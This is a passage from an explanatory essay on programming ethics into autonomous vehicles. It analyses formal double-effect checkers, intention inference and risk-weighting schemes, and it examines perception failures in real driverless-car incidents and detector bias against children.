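Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2023), in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles*, addressed the more common case where nobody has to be hit but every path exposes someone to some risk. Their planner combines five principles: minimising total risk, giving priority to the worst-off, treating people equally, taking account of responsibility, and keeping risk below an acceptable maximum. They tested it in 2,000 simulated scenarios, a much broader test than a single scenario involving a street and a wall. Simulations can show how changing a principle shifts risk between road users, but not which distribution is fair.

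A simplified example shows how such principles can conflict. Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist while another car approaches. If the overtaking car passes close to the cyclist, the risks are 6 for the cyclist, 1 for the passengers and 1 for the oncoming car. If it leaves a wide gap, they are 2, 4 and 4. Passing close has the lower total risk, 8 against 10, but the wide gap is more equal and better for the worst-off person, whose risk is 4 instead of 6. If we score each path by adding its total risk, its largest individual risk and the differences between each pair of risks, the close pass gets 8 + 6 + 10 = 24 and the wide one gets 10 + 4 + 4 = 18. The lower score is better, so the car should leave the wide gap.

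Now suppose the cyclist swerved out without looking, and the designer decides to count only half of the cyclist's risk. If the discount applies only to the total, the close pass scores 21 and the wide one 17, so the car still leaves a wide gap. If the discount applies to all three terms, it enters the calculation three times, though the designer meant to apply one modest discount for carelessness. The close pass then scores 12 and the wide one 19, so the car squeezes past the cyclist.

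### Counting the same claim twice

A person's claim can enter a decision as a weight on consequences, as a right that limits what others may do, or as both. A rule that uses both is not always counting the same thing twice. If the controller pushes a bystander off the footbridge, he dies and she also infringes his right not to be pushed. Either can happen without the other, since the lever can kill him without a push and a push can leave him unhurt.

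Age is more likely to cause double counting. Evans and colleagues noticed that it can affect both a person's valence and the estimate of how badly a crash would injure them. Suppose an impact would kill 40% of elderly pedestrians and 20% of younger ones. An old man's expected harm is already twice a young man's. If the designer then doubles his weight because old people are fragile, his claim becomes four times as strong, although he is only twice as likely to die. If the extra weight reflects a belief that society owes special respect to the old, it isn't double counting, but the German rule prohibits that kind of distinction.

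The same thing can happen with liability. The 2023 version of Ethical Valence Theory mentions that valences could reflect liability, and one of its decision rules also forbids the car to endanger people who had no part in creating the dilemma. Suppose a designer turns this ban into a penalty of 6 and gives jaywalkers a weight of one half. A car can either hit a jaywalker, causing a harm of 10, or swerve onto the pavement, causing a harm of 2 to someone standing there.

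| Rule | Hit the jaywalker | Swerve onto the pavement | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight only | 5 | 2 | Swerve |
| Penalty only | 10 | 8 | Swerve |
| Both | 5 | 8 | Hit the jaywalker |

The designer might think the jaywalker's mistake justifies either adjustment. With either one alone, the car would swerve, but with both it would hit her, although the only difference between her and the person on the pavement is that she stepped into the road. An absolute ban on harming uninvolved people would avoid this problem, because the weight would never matter when one of them was at risk. But it would also require the car to hit her even if swerving would only graze a bystander's elbow.

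McMahan's account suggests treating liability as the loss of a particular protection, without reducing the value of the person's life. The jaywalker may have a weaker complaint if the car hits her instead of swerving into somebody else. But if the ambulance's software still gives her a weight of one half, she will wait behind people with less serious injuries because she jaywalked.

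## How have other systems represented intention, act and outcome?

Several programs could check acts against the doctrine of double effect before Dubljević published his design for driverless cars in 2020. The doctrine suits a computer in one respect, because it is a list of conditions, all of which must be met, that a program can check one at a time. Translating the conditions into code is harder, because the program must represent what the agent intends and test whether a harm is a means to the good result or only a side effect.

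### The switch case as two equations

*The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) describes a software library that lets a robot judge an action by several moral principles. Its version of double effect builds on a formal semantics that Bentzen published a year earlier in *The principle of double effect applied to ethical dilemmas*.

A person first has to write a causal model of the situation. For the switch case, let a mean that the bystander throws the switch, c₁ that the one person dies, and c₂ that the five die. Two equations describe how the world works:

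c₁ := a

c₂ := not a

The modeller also supplies utilities. The one person's death counts −1 and his survival +1, while the deaths of the five count −5 and their survival +5. Throwing the switch is neither good nor bad in itself. Finally, the modeller lists what the bystander intends, which is to throw the switch and prevent c₂. The program then checks five conditions:

1. The act must not be bad in itself. Throwing the switch isn't.
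2. The agent must not intend anything bad. The one person's death is not on the list of intentions.
3. The agent must intend something good. The survival of the five is on the list.
4. No bad consequence may cause a good one. The program sets c₁ to false, so that the one person lives, but leaves a true. The five still survive, because c₂ depends only on the switch, so the death is a side effect.
5. The consequences of the act must add up to more than zero. They come to −1 + 5 = 4.

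The program therefore permits the bystander to throw the switch. If the modeller had listed only the one person's death as the intention, the second and third conditions would fail, and the program would forbid the same act. So its verdict on the hateful controller matches McMahan's view rather than Thomson's, but only if someone has entered the controller's hateful intention.

The fourth condition uses a "but-for" test, under which one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The test gives a sensible result for a care robot that tells its owner, Mr Smith, that it will end up in the junkyard unless he starts exercising. The lie gives him a false belief (−1), which motivates him to exercise, which makes him healthy (+5). Without the false belief he would not exercise, so the program classifies the belief as a means and forbids the lie,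 whereas a utilitarian robot would tell it.

The same test gives a stranger result for an overloaded boat. Four people will drown unless the crew throw the biggest passenger overboard, in which case only he drowns. Lindner and colleagues report that double effect permits throwing him in, because he would have died anyway, so the throw is not a but-for cause of his death. By that reasoning, his death is not a consequence of the throw. McMahan's example of shooting a man for his organs just before an enemy murders him has the same structure. Under the but-for test, the bullet did not cause his death, so the program would permit the shot unless the modeller had marked shooting people as bad in itself.

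### Can the man be on the track but alive?

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019), a later paper from the same group, extends the method from single acts to plans, which are sequences of actions that a robot works out. In the paper's model of the footbridge case, pushing the man changes his state from "on the bridge" to "dead on the track". When the tram advances, it kills the five if he is still on the bridge.

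To find out whether the man's death is a means, the program deletes that effect from the push and runs the plan again. This time he stays on the bridge and the five die, so his death was a means to saving them. The modeller also gave the act of pushing itself a value of −1. The push fails two conditions, and a robot using the program could give both as reasons.

The result depends on the choice of variables. In this model the man can be on the bridge or dead on the track, but he can't be on the track and alive. Suppose the modeller had used one variable for where he is and another for whether he is alive, and had made the tram stop for any body on the rails. Deleting his death would then leave his body in the tram's path, and the five would still survive. His death would count as a side effect, and only the −1 for pushing would forbid the act. This is the problem of closeness again, and the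 modeller settles it, perhaps without noticing, by deciding how many variables to use. With the two separate variables, the modeller could still forbid the push by counting being hit by a tram as bad, whether or not it kills.

Plans also make the means test slower. Suppose a robot switches on a lamp and lights a candle so that someone can see an object. Deleting one source of light makes no difference because the other still illuminates the room, so only deleting both shows that illuminating the room was the means. The program must therefore try deleting effects in every combination. The number of combinations doubles with each additional place where the effect occurs, so ten places give 1,024. Lindner and colleagues prove that checking a plan for double effect is co-NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast for every long plan. Checking a plan against utilitarianism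 belongs to a class of problems that computer scientists believe is harder still. The utilitarian check has to consider every state that any other plan could reach, whereas the double effect check only examines variations on the robot's own plan.

The planning version's proportion condition is flawed because it adds up the utilities of all the facts in the final state, including those the plan did not affect. For example, a switch might save one person by sending a tram towards five others, while twenty people stand safely on a platform. If each living person counts +1 and each death −1, the final state scores 20 + 1 − 5 = 16, which meets the condition. The other conditions are also met, since the five deaths are unintended side effects. The program would therefore permit the switch because of twenty people who were never in danger. The 2017 version avoids this by adding up only the act's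 consequences.

### Deleting the person instead of the death

In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) use a richer logic, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. Their program proves theorems about each trolley case from a set of formulas, 39 for the switch and 38 for the footbridge. These formulas describe where the trolley is at each moment, who is on which track, and what happens when the trolley reaches someone.

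In their scenarios the trolley is heading for two people, not five. Each death has a utility of −1 and everything else has 0. An act's net benefit must exceed a threshold, which they set at 0.5. Killing one person to save two gives a net benefit of 1, so both the switch and the push pass. The programmer also chooses how many time steps to count. The trolley reaches the first of the two people at the fourth time step, so a program that stopped counting at the third would leave out the deaths the act was meant to prevent.

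In their means test, the program discards every statement that mentions the victim and checks whether the good effect still follows. In the switch case, the two people still live if nobody is on the side track, but in the footbridge case they die if there is nobody to push. Thomson proposed nearly the same test when she asked whether a plan would fail if the victim vanished. Anyone reproducing the program's test should follow the paper's description in words, because the printed formula keeps the statements about the victim and discards the rest.

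The push fails only this condition. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord did not classify pushing as a forbidden kind of act, so the two verdicts differ only because of the victim's causal role. Removing the whole person also avoids the closeness problem, because nobody has to decide whether his death or his bulk stops the trolley.

But the test works badly when the same person receives both the harm and the benefit. Suppose an operation cures a patient and leaves a scar. If the program discards every formula that mentions the patient, it can no longer prove that she recovers, so it would classify the scar as a means to the cure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord concede that their definition becomes unintuitive when the two effects involve the same object. In their example, a bat breaks a window, and removing the objects involved in the blow also removes the window.

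The program infers the agent's intention from a duty. The programmer states that the agent ought to save the two people. If the agent knows what situation it is in and believes it has this duty, the program infers that it intends to save them. That is a fair assumption about a machine built to do its duty, but it does not account for the hateful controller, who also knows her duty.

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted a condition that earlier formal versions had left out. If an act has bad effects, the agent should wish that the situation were different and the act unnecessary. They did not implement this condition because a program would have to reason about what the agent would prefer in circumstances that do not exist.

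In the tests they did run, simulating each scenario with the action took about a second. Checking the means condition took 0.49 seconds for the switch case and 0.055 seconds for the push case. Larger problems could take much longer. The logic also cannot represent uncertainty.

They hoped that a checker like this could supervise machines not built on logic, provided those machines exposed at least their intentions and prohibitions. They imagined two driverless cars that each have to hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs. The cars have the same utility function and the same available actions, yet only the car without that liking complies with double effect. A checker with access only to the cars' behaviour in this one crash could not tell them apart. Asking the cars about their intentions would help only if their answers were honest.

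### Proportion without arithmetic

The programs above measure proportion by adding up numbers. In *Embedded ethics*, Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018) instead have the designer state which facts are preferable to others and which harms are proportionate to which benefits. Their system labels each decision acceptable, unacceptable or undetermined under utilitarianism, deontology and double effect.

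One system leaves intention out of the doctrine of double effect, on the simplifying assumption that nobody has designed the machine to pursue bad results. The three remaining rules are that the decision must be good or neutral in itself, harm must not be the means to a benefit, and the harms must be proportionate to the benefits. In the footbridge case, pushing the person satisfies only the last rule. Doing nothing satisfies the first two but fails the third, because five deaths are out of proportion to one person's survival. The system therefore rules out both options, leaving the machine no permissible choice.

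Their main example is a military drone on its way to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an ammunition factory. Before the drone arrives, the launcher fires at a supply shed near some civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which would protect the civilians but destroy the drone and leave the factory under threat. Or it can carry on and destroy the launcher, but the civilians will be harmed.

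| | Protect the civilians | Destroy the launcher |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism, ranking people above goods | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| Deontology | Acceptable | Acceptable |
| Double effect | Unacceptable | Depends on how harms and benefits are compared |

Double effect rules out protecting the civilians because the drone saves them by being destroyed, which the designer has listed as a harm. Bonnemains and colleagues themselves suggest that people might expect a machine to sacrifice itself for a human life. A modeller could probably reverse the verdict by treating the interception of the missile and the loss of the drone as separate facts, since only the interception is needed to protect the civilians.

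The verdict on destroying the launcher depends on how the designer extends proportion from single facts to groups. Under one criterion, every harm must be proportionate to at least one benefit. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that harm to the civilians is proportionate to saving the factory, so the decision passes. Under the other criterion, every benefit must have at least one harm that is proportionate to it. The drone's survival is one of the benefits, and harm to civilians is not proportionate to it, so the decision fails.

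Under the second criterion, an extra benefit can oddly make an act worse. If the decision would also save the drone's paintwork, it would fail for that reason alone. Neither criterion deals properly with numbers. Suppose a decision would kill ten people and save five, and the designer lists the ten deaths separately. Each death on its own is proportionate to saving five lives, so the decision satisfies both criteria. Bonnemains and colleagues had good reason to avoid putting a factory and a human life on one numerical scale, but deaths are easy to count, and their comparison ignores the number of deaths unless the designer combines them into a single fact.

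### Why the programs disagree

| Program | Throw the switch | Push the man | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindner and colleagues, 2017 | Permitted | Not modelled | Does not apply, or permitted |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2019 | Permitted | Forbidden: bad act, harm as a means | Fails on proportion (−4) |
| Govindarajulu and Bringsjord | Permitted | Forbidden: harm as a means | No verdict |
| Bonnemains and colleagues | No verdict | Unacceptable: bad act, harm as a means | Unacceptable: out of proportion |

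Where the programs give verdicts on the switch and the push, those verdicts match, but the programs treat doing nothing differently. In the 2017 model, refraining from action never causes harm, though it may let harm happen. The paper's table of results therefore marks double effect as not applicable to refraining, while its text says that refraining from throwing the switch is permissible. Bonnemains and colleagues treat waiting as a decision like any other and hold the agent responsible for its results. The −4 comes from applying the 2019 paper's utilities to a plan with no actions, in which the five die and the one lives. The programs thus differ on whether letting people die needs the same justification as killing them, a question on which Foot's explanation of the trolley cases depended.

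All of these programs need a person to list the available acts, the causal links, and which facts are good or bad. The first three also need utilities or an equivalent, and either an intention or a duty from which to derive one. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) criticises HERA because the robot cannot revise its causal graph when it learns something new. The tests so far mostly show that the programs reproduce verdicts on cases their authors chose and modelled.

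HERA allows for uncertainty about what is valuable. In a toy example, a robot does not know whether baking a cake is good or bad, or whether killing three people is. It starts with four models, one for each combination, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It assumes that people are four times as likely to praise a good thing as a bad one, and four times as likely to condemn a bad thing as a good one. After seeing someone praise a cake and someone condemn a killing, it gives a probability of 0.64 to the model in which cakes are good and deaths are bad. Under the principle of double effect, it is then 80% confident that it may bake and 20% confident that it may kill. To rule out killing with more confidence, it would need more evidence, or to start out more confident that killing is bad.

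The library also leaves open what a robot should do when its principles conflict. The survey *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) places HERA among hybrid systems that specify no hierarchy between ethical theories. Lindner and colleagues regard disagreement between principles as useful, because the robot can hesitate and ask a person. That would work in Mr Smith's kitchen, but not at a tram switch, where the robot would have no time to ask.

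Lindner and Bentzen later extended the library in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018), which adds a check of whether a plan treats someone merely as a means. A different group rebuilt HERA as Juno, the system used in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024). The printed formula for Juno's means condition is stricter than its description in words. In the description, a harm must not cause anything good, but the formula requires everything a harm causes to be bad. A harm with a neutral result, such as a bruise that leads someone to fill in a form, would therefore violate the formula.

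### Inferring what someone was trying to do

A checker that needs to know an agent's intentions is of little use if the agent will not reveal them. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) model how an observer might infer those intentions from the agent's actions. They aimed to explain human judgement, but their method could also help software monitor a human controller.

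The model represents a decision as a diagram of choices, events and utilities, connected by arrows that show what affects what. It assumes that the agent picks the plan with the highest expected utility. To find out what the agent intended, it removes parts of the diagram and recalculates the best plan. The agent's intention is the smallest set of parts whose removal would change the plan.

In the switch case, an agent who values everyone's life would throw the switch even if the workman were not there, so his death is a side effect. She would not throw it if the five were not there, because the model attaches a small penalty to using it, so she intends to save them. An agent who cares about the five but also hates the workman has two reasons to throw the switch, each sufficient on its own. Removing either the workman or the five would not change her plan, but removing both would, so the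 model classes both the death and the rescue as intended.

In the model, an agent who switches the trolley onto the track that loops back intends it to hit the man but not to kill him, because hitting him would stop the trolley even if he survived. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid the closeness problem by treating the hit itself as a harm. They note that people find throwing the switch less permissible on the loop than on the ordinary side track.

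They also devised a case that shows why the whole plan matters. A trolley is heading for one person. Throwing a switch sends it towards five, but a second switch further along can send it onto an empty track. A program that judged the first action in isolation would classify it as endangering five people to save one, whereas the model treats it as part of a plan to save all six.

An observer usually doesn't know what the agent wants, so the model begins with assumptions about how common various desires are. It assigns a 10% chance that the agent wants to kill as many people as possible. Otherwise, for each track, there is a 5% chance that she wants the people on it dead. The model generates imaginary agents with these desires, works out what each would do, and keeps the ones who would do what the real agent did.

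Suppose the controller diverts the tram from five people to one. Without the model's random variation, both people who want to save lives and people who hate only the man on the side track would do this, so the probability that she meant to kill him stays at about 5%. Nobody who valued all the lives equally would divert the tram from one person to five, so if she does that, the probability rises to 100%, though random variation would make it lower. The model can therefore detect malice only when it leads someone to do something a kind person wouldn't.

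The final step combines intention with outcome. Let h be the probability that the agent intended harm, and n the number of lives saved minus the number lost. The predicted permissibility, from 0 to 1, is

0.8 × 1/(1 + e^(−7(0.3 − h))) + 0.2 × 1/(1 + e^(−0.3n))

The first part falls as harmful intention becomes more likely, and the second rises with the number of lives saved. Putting the tram case into this formula gives the following values.

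| Case | h | n | Permissibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverts from five to one, motive unknown | 0.05 | 4 | 0.84 |
| Diverts from five to one, certainly out of hatred | 1 | 4 | 0.16 |
| Diverts from fifty to one, certainly out of hatred | 1 | 49 | 0.21 |
| Diverts from one to five, motive unknown | 1 | −4 | 0.05 |

This is a weighted sum, like the ADC formula, but the second part contributes at most 0.2. A hateful controller's rating therefore can't rise above about 0.21, however many lives she saves. An additive rule can work almost like an absolute prohibition if the scores have an upper limit.

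The two parts also overlap. The number of people on each track affects the second part directly and the first part indirectly, because the observer uses it to infer the agent's intention. Diverting the tram towards five people therefore lowers the rating twice. That may describe how people judge accurately, but an engineer who copied the formula should know that the number of people affects the rating more than the weight of 0.2 suggests.

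The formula does not represent the kind of act. Pushing a man off a bridge and sending a trolley round a loop towards him would get the same rating if the observer inferred the same intention and the same number of people survived. Thomson thought sending the trolley was permissible but pushing the man was not. The model would need another term to represent her view.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the model against the judgements of 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants read 11 versions of the switch case, in which a man called Hank diverts the trolley. Each track held one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother. They answered whether Hank acted permissibly, whether he threw the switch in order to kill the people on one track, and whether he threw it in order to save those on the other. They also judged whether Hank thought all lives were equal or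 only loved ones mattered.

The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average answers. A simpler version with only three of the five adjustable assumptions had a correlation of 0.95. People found the action more permissible the more lives it saved, and less permissible if it killed the brother instead of a stranger. They found saving the brother less permissible the more strangers died.

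The fit is impressive, but the data are averages over variations of one track layout. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did not collect new ratings for the loop or the track with two switches, and they report no test in which they fixed the assumptions using some cases and then predicted others. Several of the assumptions would also be hard to defend in a machine. For instance, the fitted model assumes that someone who puts loved ones first values a brother as much as 30 strangers. That may describe Hank, but a machine should not control a tram on that basis.

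### Scoring the whole situation at once

Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester take a different approach in their proposal for Augmented Utilitarianism. A simple utilitarian machine scores only outcomes. Theirs would have a goal function, a formula for how desirable a situation is, that scores the agent, the action and those acted upon together, and in context. In simplified notation, the machine would maximise

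U(agent, action, those affected, context)

instead of U(outcome). The double effect programs have no separate place for the status of the victim, but this function does. Ethical Valence Theory ranks people before weighing their claims against expected harm, whereas this function could make a person's status matter more for some acts than for others.

The proposal does not commit a designer to any of the usual rules for combining factors. A function of this kind could let a good motive improve the judgement of a helpful act but not of a harmful one, or forbid pushing a bystander while permitting the controller to push the saboteur. It could also be a weighted sum. This flexibility answers Kagan's objection to adding up factors, but only by leaving the designer to specify how the factors interact.

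A designer also has to decide which features of a situation the function should include. In 2025, researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, showed traffic scenarios to 100 participants and used their responses to find out which of 11 attributes mattered. It is sensible to start with the attributes, because no choice of weights can make up for a missing one. But a designer who knows that people care about both the driver's behaviour and the pedestrian's vulnerability still has to work out how much each should count, and whether careless driving should count for more when the pedestrian is a child.

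The number of scores grows quickly if the attributes can interact. If each of the 11 attributes had only two values, an additive function would need 12 numbers, including a baseline. Allowing every pair of attributes to interact would raise this to 67, and allowing all interactions would raise it to 2,048. To produce one rating for each combination, 100 participants would each have to rate more than 20 different situations. A designer would therefore have to assume that most of the attributes don't interact, and could test that assumption only by asking people about situations in which several attributes change at once.

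## Can a machine obtain the facts these judgements need?

The tram controller knows how many people are on each line, who they are and what the lever does. A machine in the street has to infer such facts from sensor readings. A mistake in any of them can change the verdict, even if the rule for combining the factors is good.

### What counts as the act?

Suppose an empty driverless car stops in front of a truck. The car has braked and blocked the road. If the truck's driver is running from the police, the car has also detained a suspect. All three descriptions are true of the same movement, but different rules apply to each.

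| Description | What the car must know | Rule that might apply |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | Its own speed and what is behind it | Brake whenever it is safe |
| Blocking the road | The road layout and whether traffic can get past | Do not obstruct traffic |
| Detaining a suspect | Who is in the truck, what they have done and whether they can leave | Leave arrests to the police, except perhaps to prevent serious harm |

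Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) describes a man who pumps poisoned water into a house. He is moving his arm, working a pump, filling a tank and poisoning the household, and Anscombe held that this is one action under four descriptions. All four descriptions are true, so better sensors would not help a machine choose between them. A designer could require an act to pass under every true description, but nearly every act would fail under at least one. For example, a car that brakes for a child may also be delaying an ambulance.

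Even when everyone agrees which description of a situation matters, a machine can get that description wrong. Drivers may usually pass a stopped vehicle, but not a school bus with its red lights flashing. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the US National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A driverless Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing and stop arms out. The car sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

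The car's software had the right rule and asked a human the right question, but one wrong answer made it fail. A conjunctive or lexical rule would not have caught the mistake, because the act no longer appeared to break any rule. In the ADC model's weighted sum, with a weight of 0.3 on the deed, scoring the deed 5 instead of 1 raises the total by 1.2 points on a five-point scale.

Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, reports that the Austin school district documented 23 illegal passes by Waymo cars, some of them after the company had updated its software. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses every week. Both claims can be true, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week in 2025, according to the road safety regulator NHTSA, and at that scale even rare errors would keep recurring.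 The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that Waymo later said it had received no citations since March 2026.

### Who is driving, and why?

A van runs a red light and mounts the pavement. The driver may be attacking pedestrians, having a seizure or steering around a child who is outside the view of a nearby car's cameras. The van's movements may be the same in all three cases for the second or two in which that car has to respond. Software can infer a motive by estimating which motives would make the behaviour likely, as Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model does, but this helps little when several motives would.

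Character is even harder to infer, because it has to be judged over many occasions and one car may be near another for only a few seconds. A woman who drives badly because her son has just been in an accident may usually be a careful driver. A machine could learn this from years of her driving records, but only if someone kept such records on everyone.

The rarity of attackers creates a further problem, which some invented figures can illustrate. Suppose an attacker drives one vehicle in a million, and a detector flags 99% of attackers and 0.1% of everyone else. Among 100 million vehicles, the results would be:

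| | Vehicles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 99 |
| Everyone else | 99,999,900 | About 100,000 |

Only about one flag in a thousand is right. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attacker | flag) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the figure to about 50% for vehicles that both detectors flagged, but only if their errors were independent. Two cars watching the same driver have a seizure would probably make the same mistake. If one car broadcast its flag to the others, as in Dubljević's proposal for friend-or-foe tags, the whole fleet could act on a single error.

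Dubljević can fairly reply that his tags respond to serious harm, not to suspicious driving. Among vehicles that have just driven through a crowd, attackers are much more common than one in a million. If they made up one in ten and the detector kept its error rates, 99% of its flags in this group would be right. But the 0.1% false-positive rate came from ordinary traffic, and an innocent driver who has just hit a crowd looks much more like an attacker than an ordinary commuter does. If the detector flagged half of these innocent drivers, only 18% of its flags would be right.

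How much this matters depends on what the machine does with a flag. Let p be the probability that the flag is right, B the benefit of acting on a correct flag and C the cost of acting on a wrong one. Acting on the flag is worthwhile if

pB > (1 − p)C

In the original example, B must be more than about a thousand times C. Keeping further away from a flagged vehicle might meet that condition, since it does almost no harm to an innocent driver. Refusing to swerve out of the vehicle's way would not, because B and C are then both measured in lives. For every attacker who lost the other cars' protection, about a thousand innocent drivers would lose it too.

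These mistakes might also affect some people more than others. In a town with bad roads, drivers often swerve around potholes. If the detector wrongly flags 0.3% of drivers there, compared with 0.1% elsewhere, innocent drivers in that town lose protection three times as often, even though attackers are no more common there. Police who followed up the flags would then record more minor offences in the town, and a system trained on those records might treat living there as a sign of danger.

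Transponders would spare a car some of this guesswork, and Dubljević wanted their tags to stop attackers from exploiting predictable cars. But attackers could exploit the tags too. Someone who steals a delivery van also gets its good record, and a hacker who got an ambulance tagged as an enemy would make every nearby car treat it as one. Digital signatures can show which device sent a report, but not whether the report is true.

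### Where is everyone going?

The consequences of a driving decision depend on where people and vehicles will be a few seconds later. In March 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night and outside a crosswalk. The NTSB's accident report describes what the software recorded.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
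|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

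The software predicted an object's path from its previous positions and from a goal typical of its label. For example, it predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along it. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its previous positions. The sensors detected Herzberg for more than five seconds, but because her label kept changing, the software did not work out that she was steadily crossing the road.

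By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 50 metres away 2.6 seconds before impact and could have stopped in about 42 metres, even within the braking limits Uber had set. A correct prediction at that point would have saved her. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's positions when its label changed. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators it estimated that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, but it already knew the details of the crash when it made that estimate.

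Newer systems have made odd mistakes too. Waymo (2024) reported that one of its cars hit a pickup truck on tow after mispredicting its motion. A few minutes later, another Waymo car hit the same pickup. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* explains that the software could make this error when a towed vehicle was at a persistent angle to the tow truck and did not follow directly behind it. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software. Two cars with the same software may well make the same unusual mistake within minutes of each other, which would be unlikely with two human drivers.

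### Expected harm and actual harm

There are some facts that no sensor can detect. On 23 January 2026, a child in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road near her school from behind a stopped vehicle, and a Waymo car hit her, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's claim that the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The comparison comes from Waymo's own model and concerns a driver in the same situation, so it does not show whether the car should already have been going more slowly. Although the car's software could not detect the child before she emerged, it could have allowed for the chance that a child would run out.

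Suppose, with invented numbers, that a child runs out on one morning in a thousand. Hitting her causes a harm of 50 at the higher speed and 10 at a lower one, and slowing down always causes 0.02 of harm through delay. The expected harm is

- at the higher speed, 0.001 × 50 = 0.05
- at the lower speed, 0.001 × 10 + 0.02 = 0.03

The car should slow down. Yet on 999 mornings out of a thousand nobody runs out, and the actual results make slowing down look like a waste of time. Training a system on the results of a few hundred quiet mornings could teach it to drive faster. People may need the actual results to decide whom to compensate, but a machine choosing its speed can use only the expected ones. This also counts against Pflanzer and colleagues' suggestion that people could score consequences afterwards.

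### When should the counting stop?

Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, argues that a driverless car makes a sequence of choices, not one fateful choice. She expected such cars to use a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. The car never knows the exact state of the world, because its sensors have a limited range, objects block its view, and the scene changes while it processes the readings. It therefore holds a set of probabilities, chooses an action, takes new readings and updates the probabilities. Its aim is to get the largest expected total reward, which the standard formula gives as

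E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here E is the expected value, r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, so later rewards and harms count for less.

Suppose the car takes ten steps a second and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A harm five seconds away then counts for about 61% as much as an immediate one, and a harm one minute away for about 0.24%. A car that let Dubljević's attackers drive past would give almost no weight to the harm they did in the next street a minute later. The engineer may have chosen 0.99 to keep the arithmetic manageable, but that choice also determines how much the car weighs harm to later victims.

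A car cannot look ahead indefinitely, though. If it has five options at each step and other road users can respond in three ways, there are 15 possible futures after one step and about 577 billion after ten. Uncertainty is a weaker reason for discounting later harms, because the probabilities should already reflect it and discounting would count it twice.

### Which people does the machine miss?

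A machine can follow a rule that puts people above animals only if it can tell them apart. The NTSB reports that Uber's software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It had no category for animals, so it could not give dogs a status of their own. Volvo's factory-fitted safety system could detect large animals, but Uber disabled that system whenever Uber's own software was driving.

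With the right categories, a machine would still be unsure which one applied. Suppose a dog's life counts for a hundredth of a person's, and the shape ahead is 95% likely to be a dog and 5% likely to be a crawling child. Its expected weight is

0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0595

This is about six times the weight assigned to a dog, and nearly all of it comes from the small chance that the shape is a child. A machine that acted only on the most likely label would ignore that chance.

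In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images from four datasets. All eight missed a larger share of children than of adults, with averages of 43.89% and 23.75%. Even Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate, missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults. Li and colleagues suggest that children are harder to detect because they take up less of the image.

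Results were worse at night, when the detectors missed 63.20% of children and 37.72% of adults. They missed 36.57% of women and 33.20% of men at night, but there was almost no difference between the sexes by day. The average difference between people with light and dark skin was small and not statistically significant.

Li and colleagues tested research software on single images, whereas a car can combine many images with readings from other sensors, so these figures do not show that a driverless taxi would miss two children in five. The sample also included only 591 labelled children, against 19,524 adults. However, the researchers used only people who were reasonably large in the image and mostly unobstructed, which made them relatively easy to detect. More images of the same child may not help much, because whatever made her hard to detect in the first may do so in the next.

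If a car relied on such a detector alone, it would treat children and adults unequally even if its rule treated them equally. It would detect 56% of children and 76% of adults, so the average child would get about 74% as much consideration as the average adult. The German rule against distinguishing people by age would not prevent this, because nobody has programmed the car to prefer adults. Giving children a higher weight would not solve the problem, because it would help only the children the car had detected.

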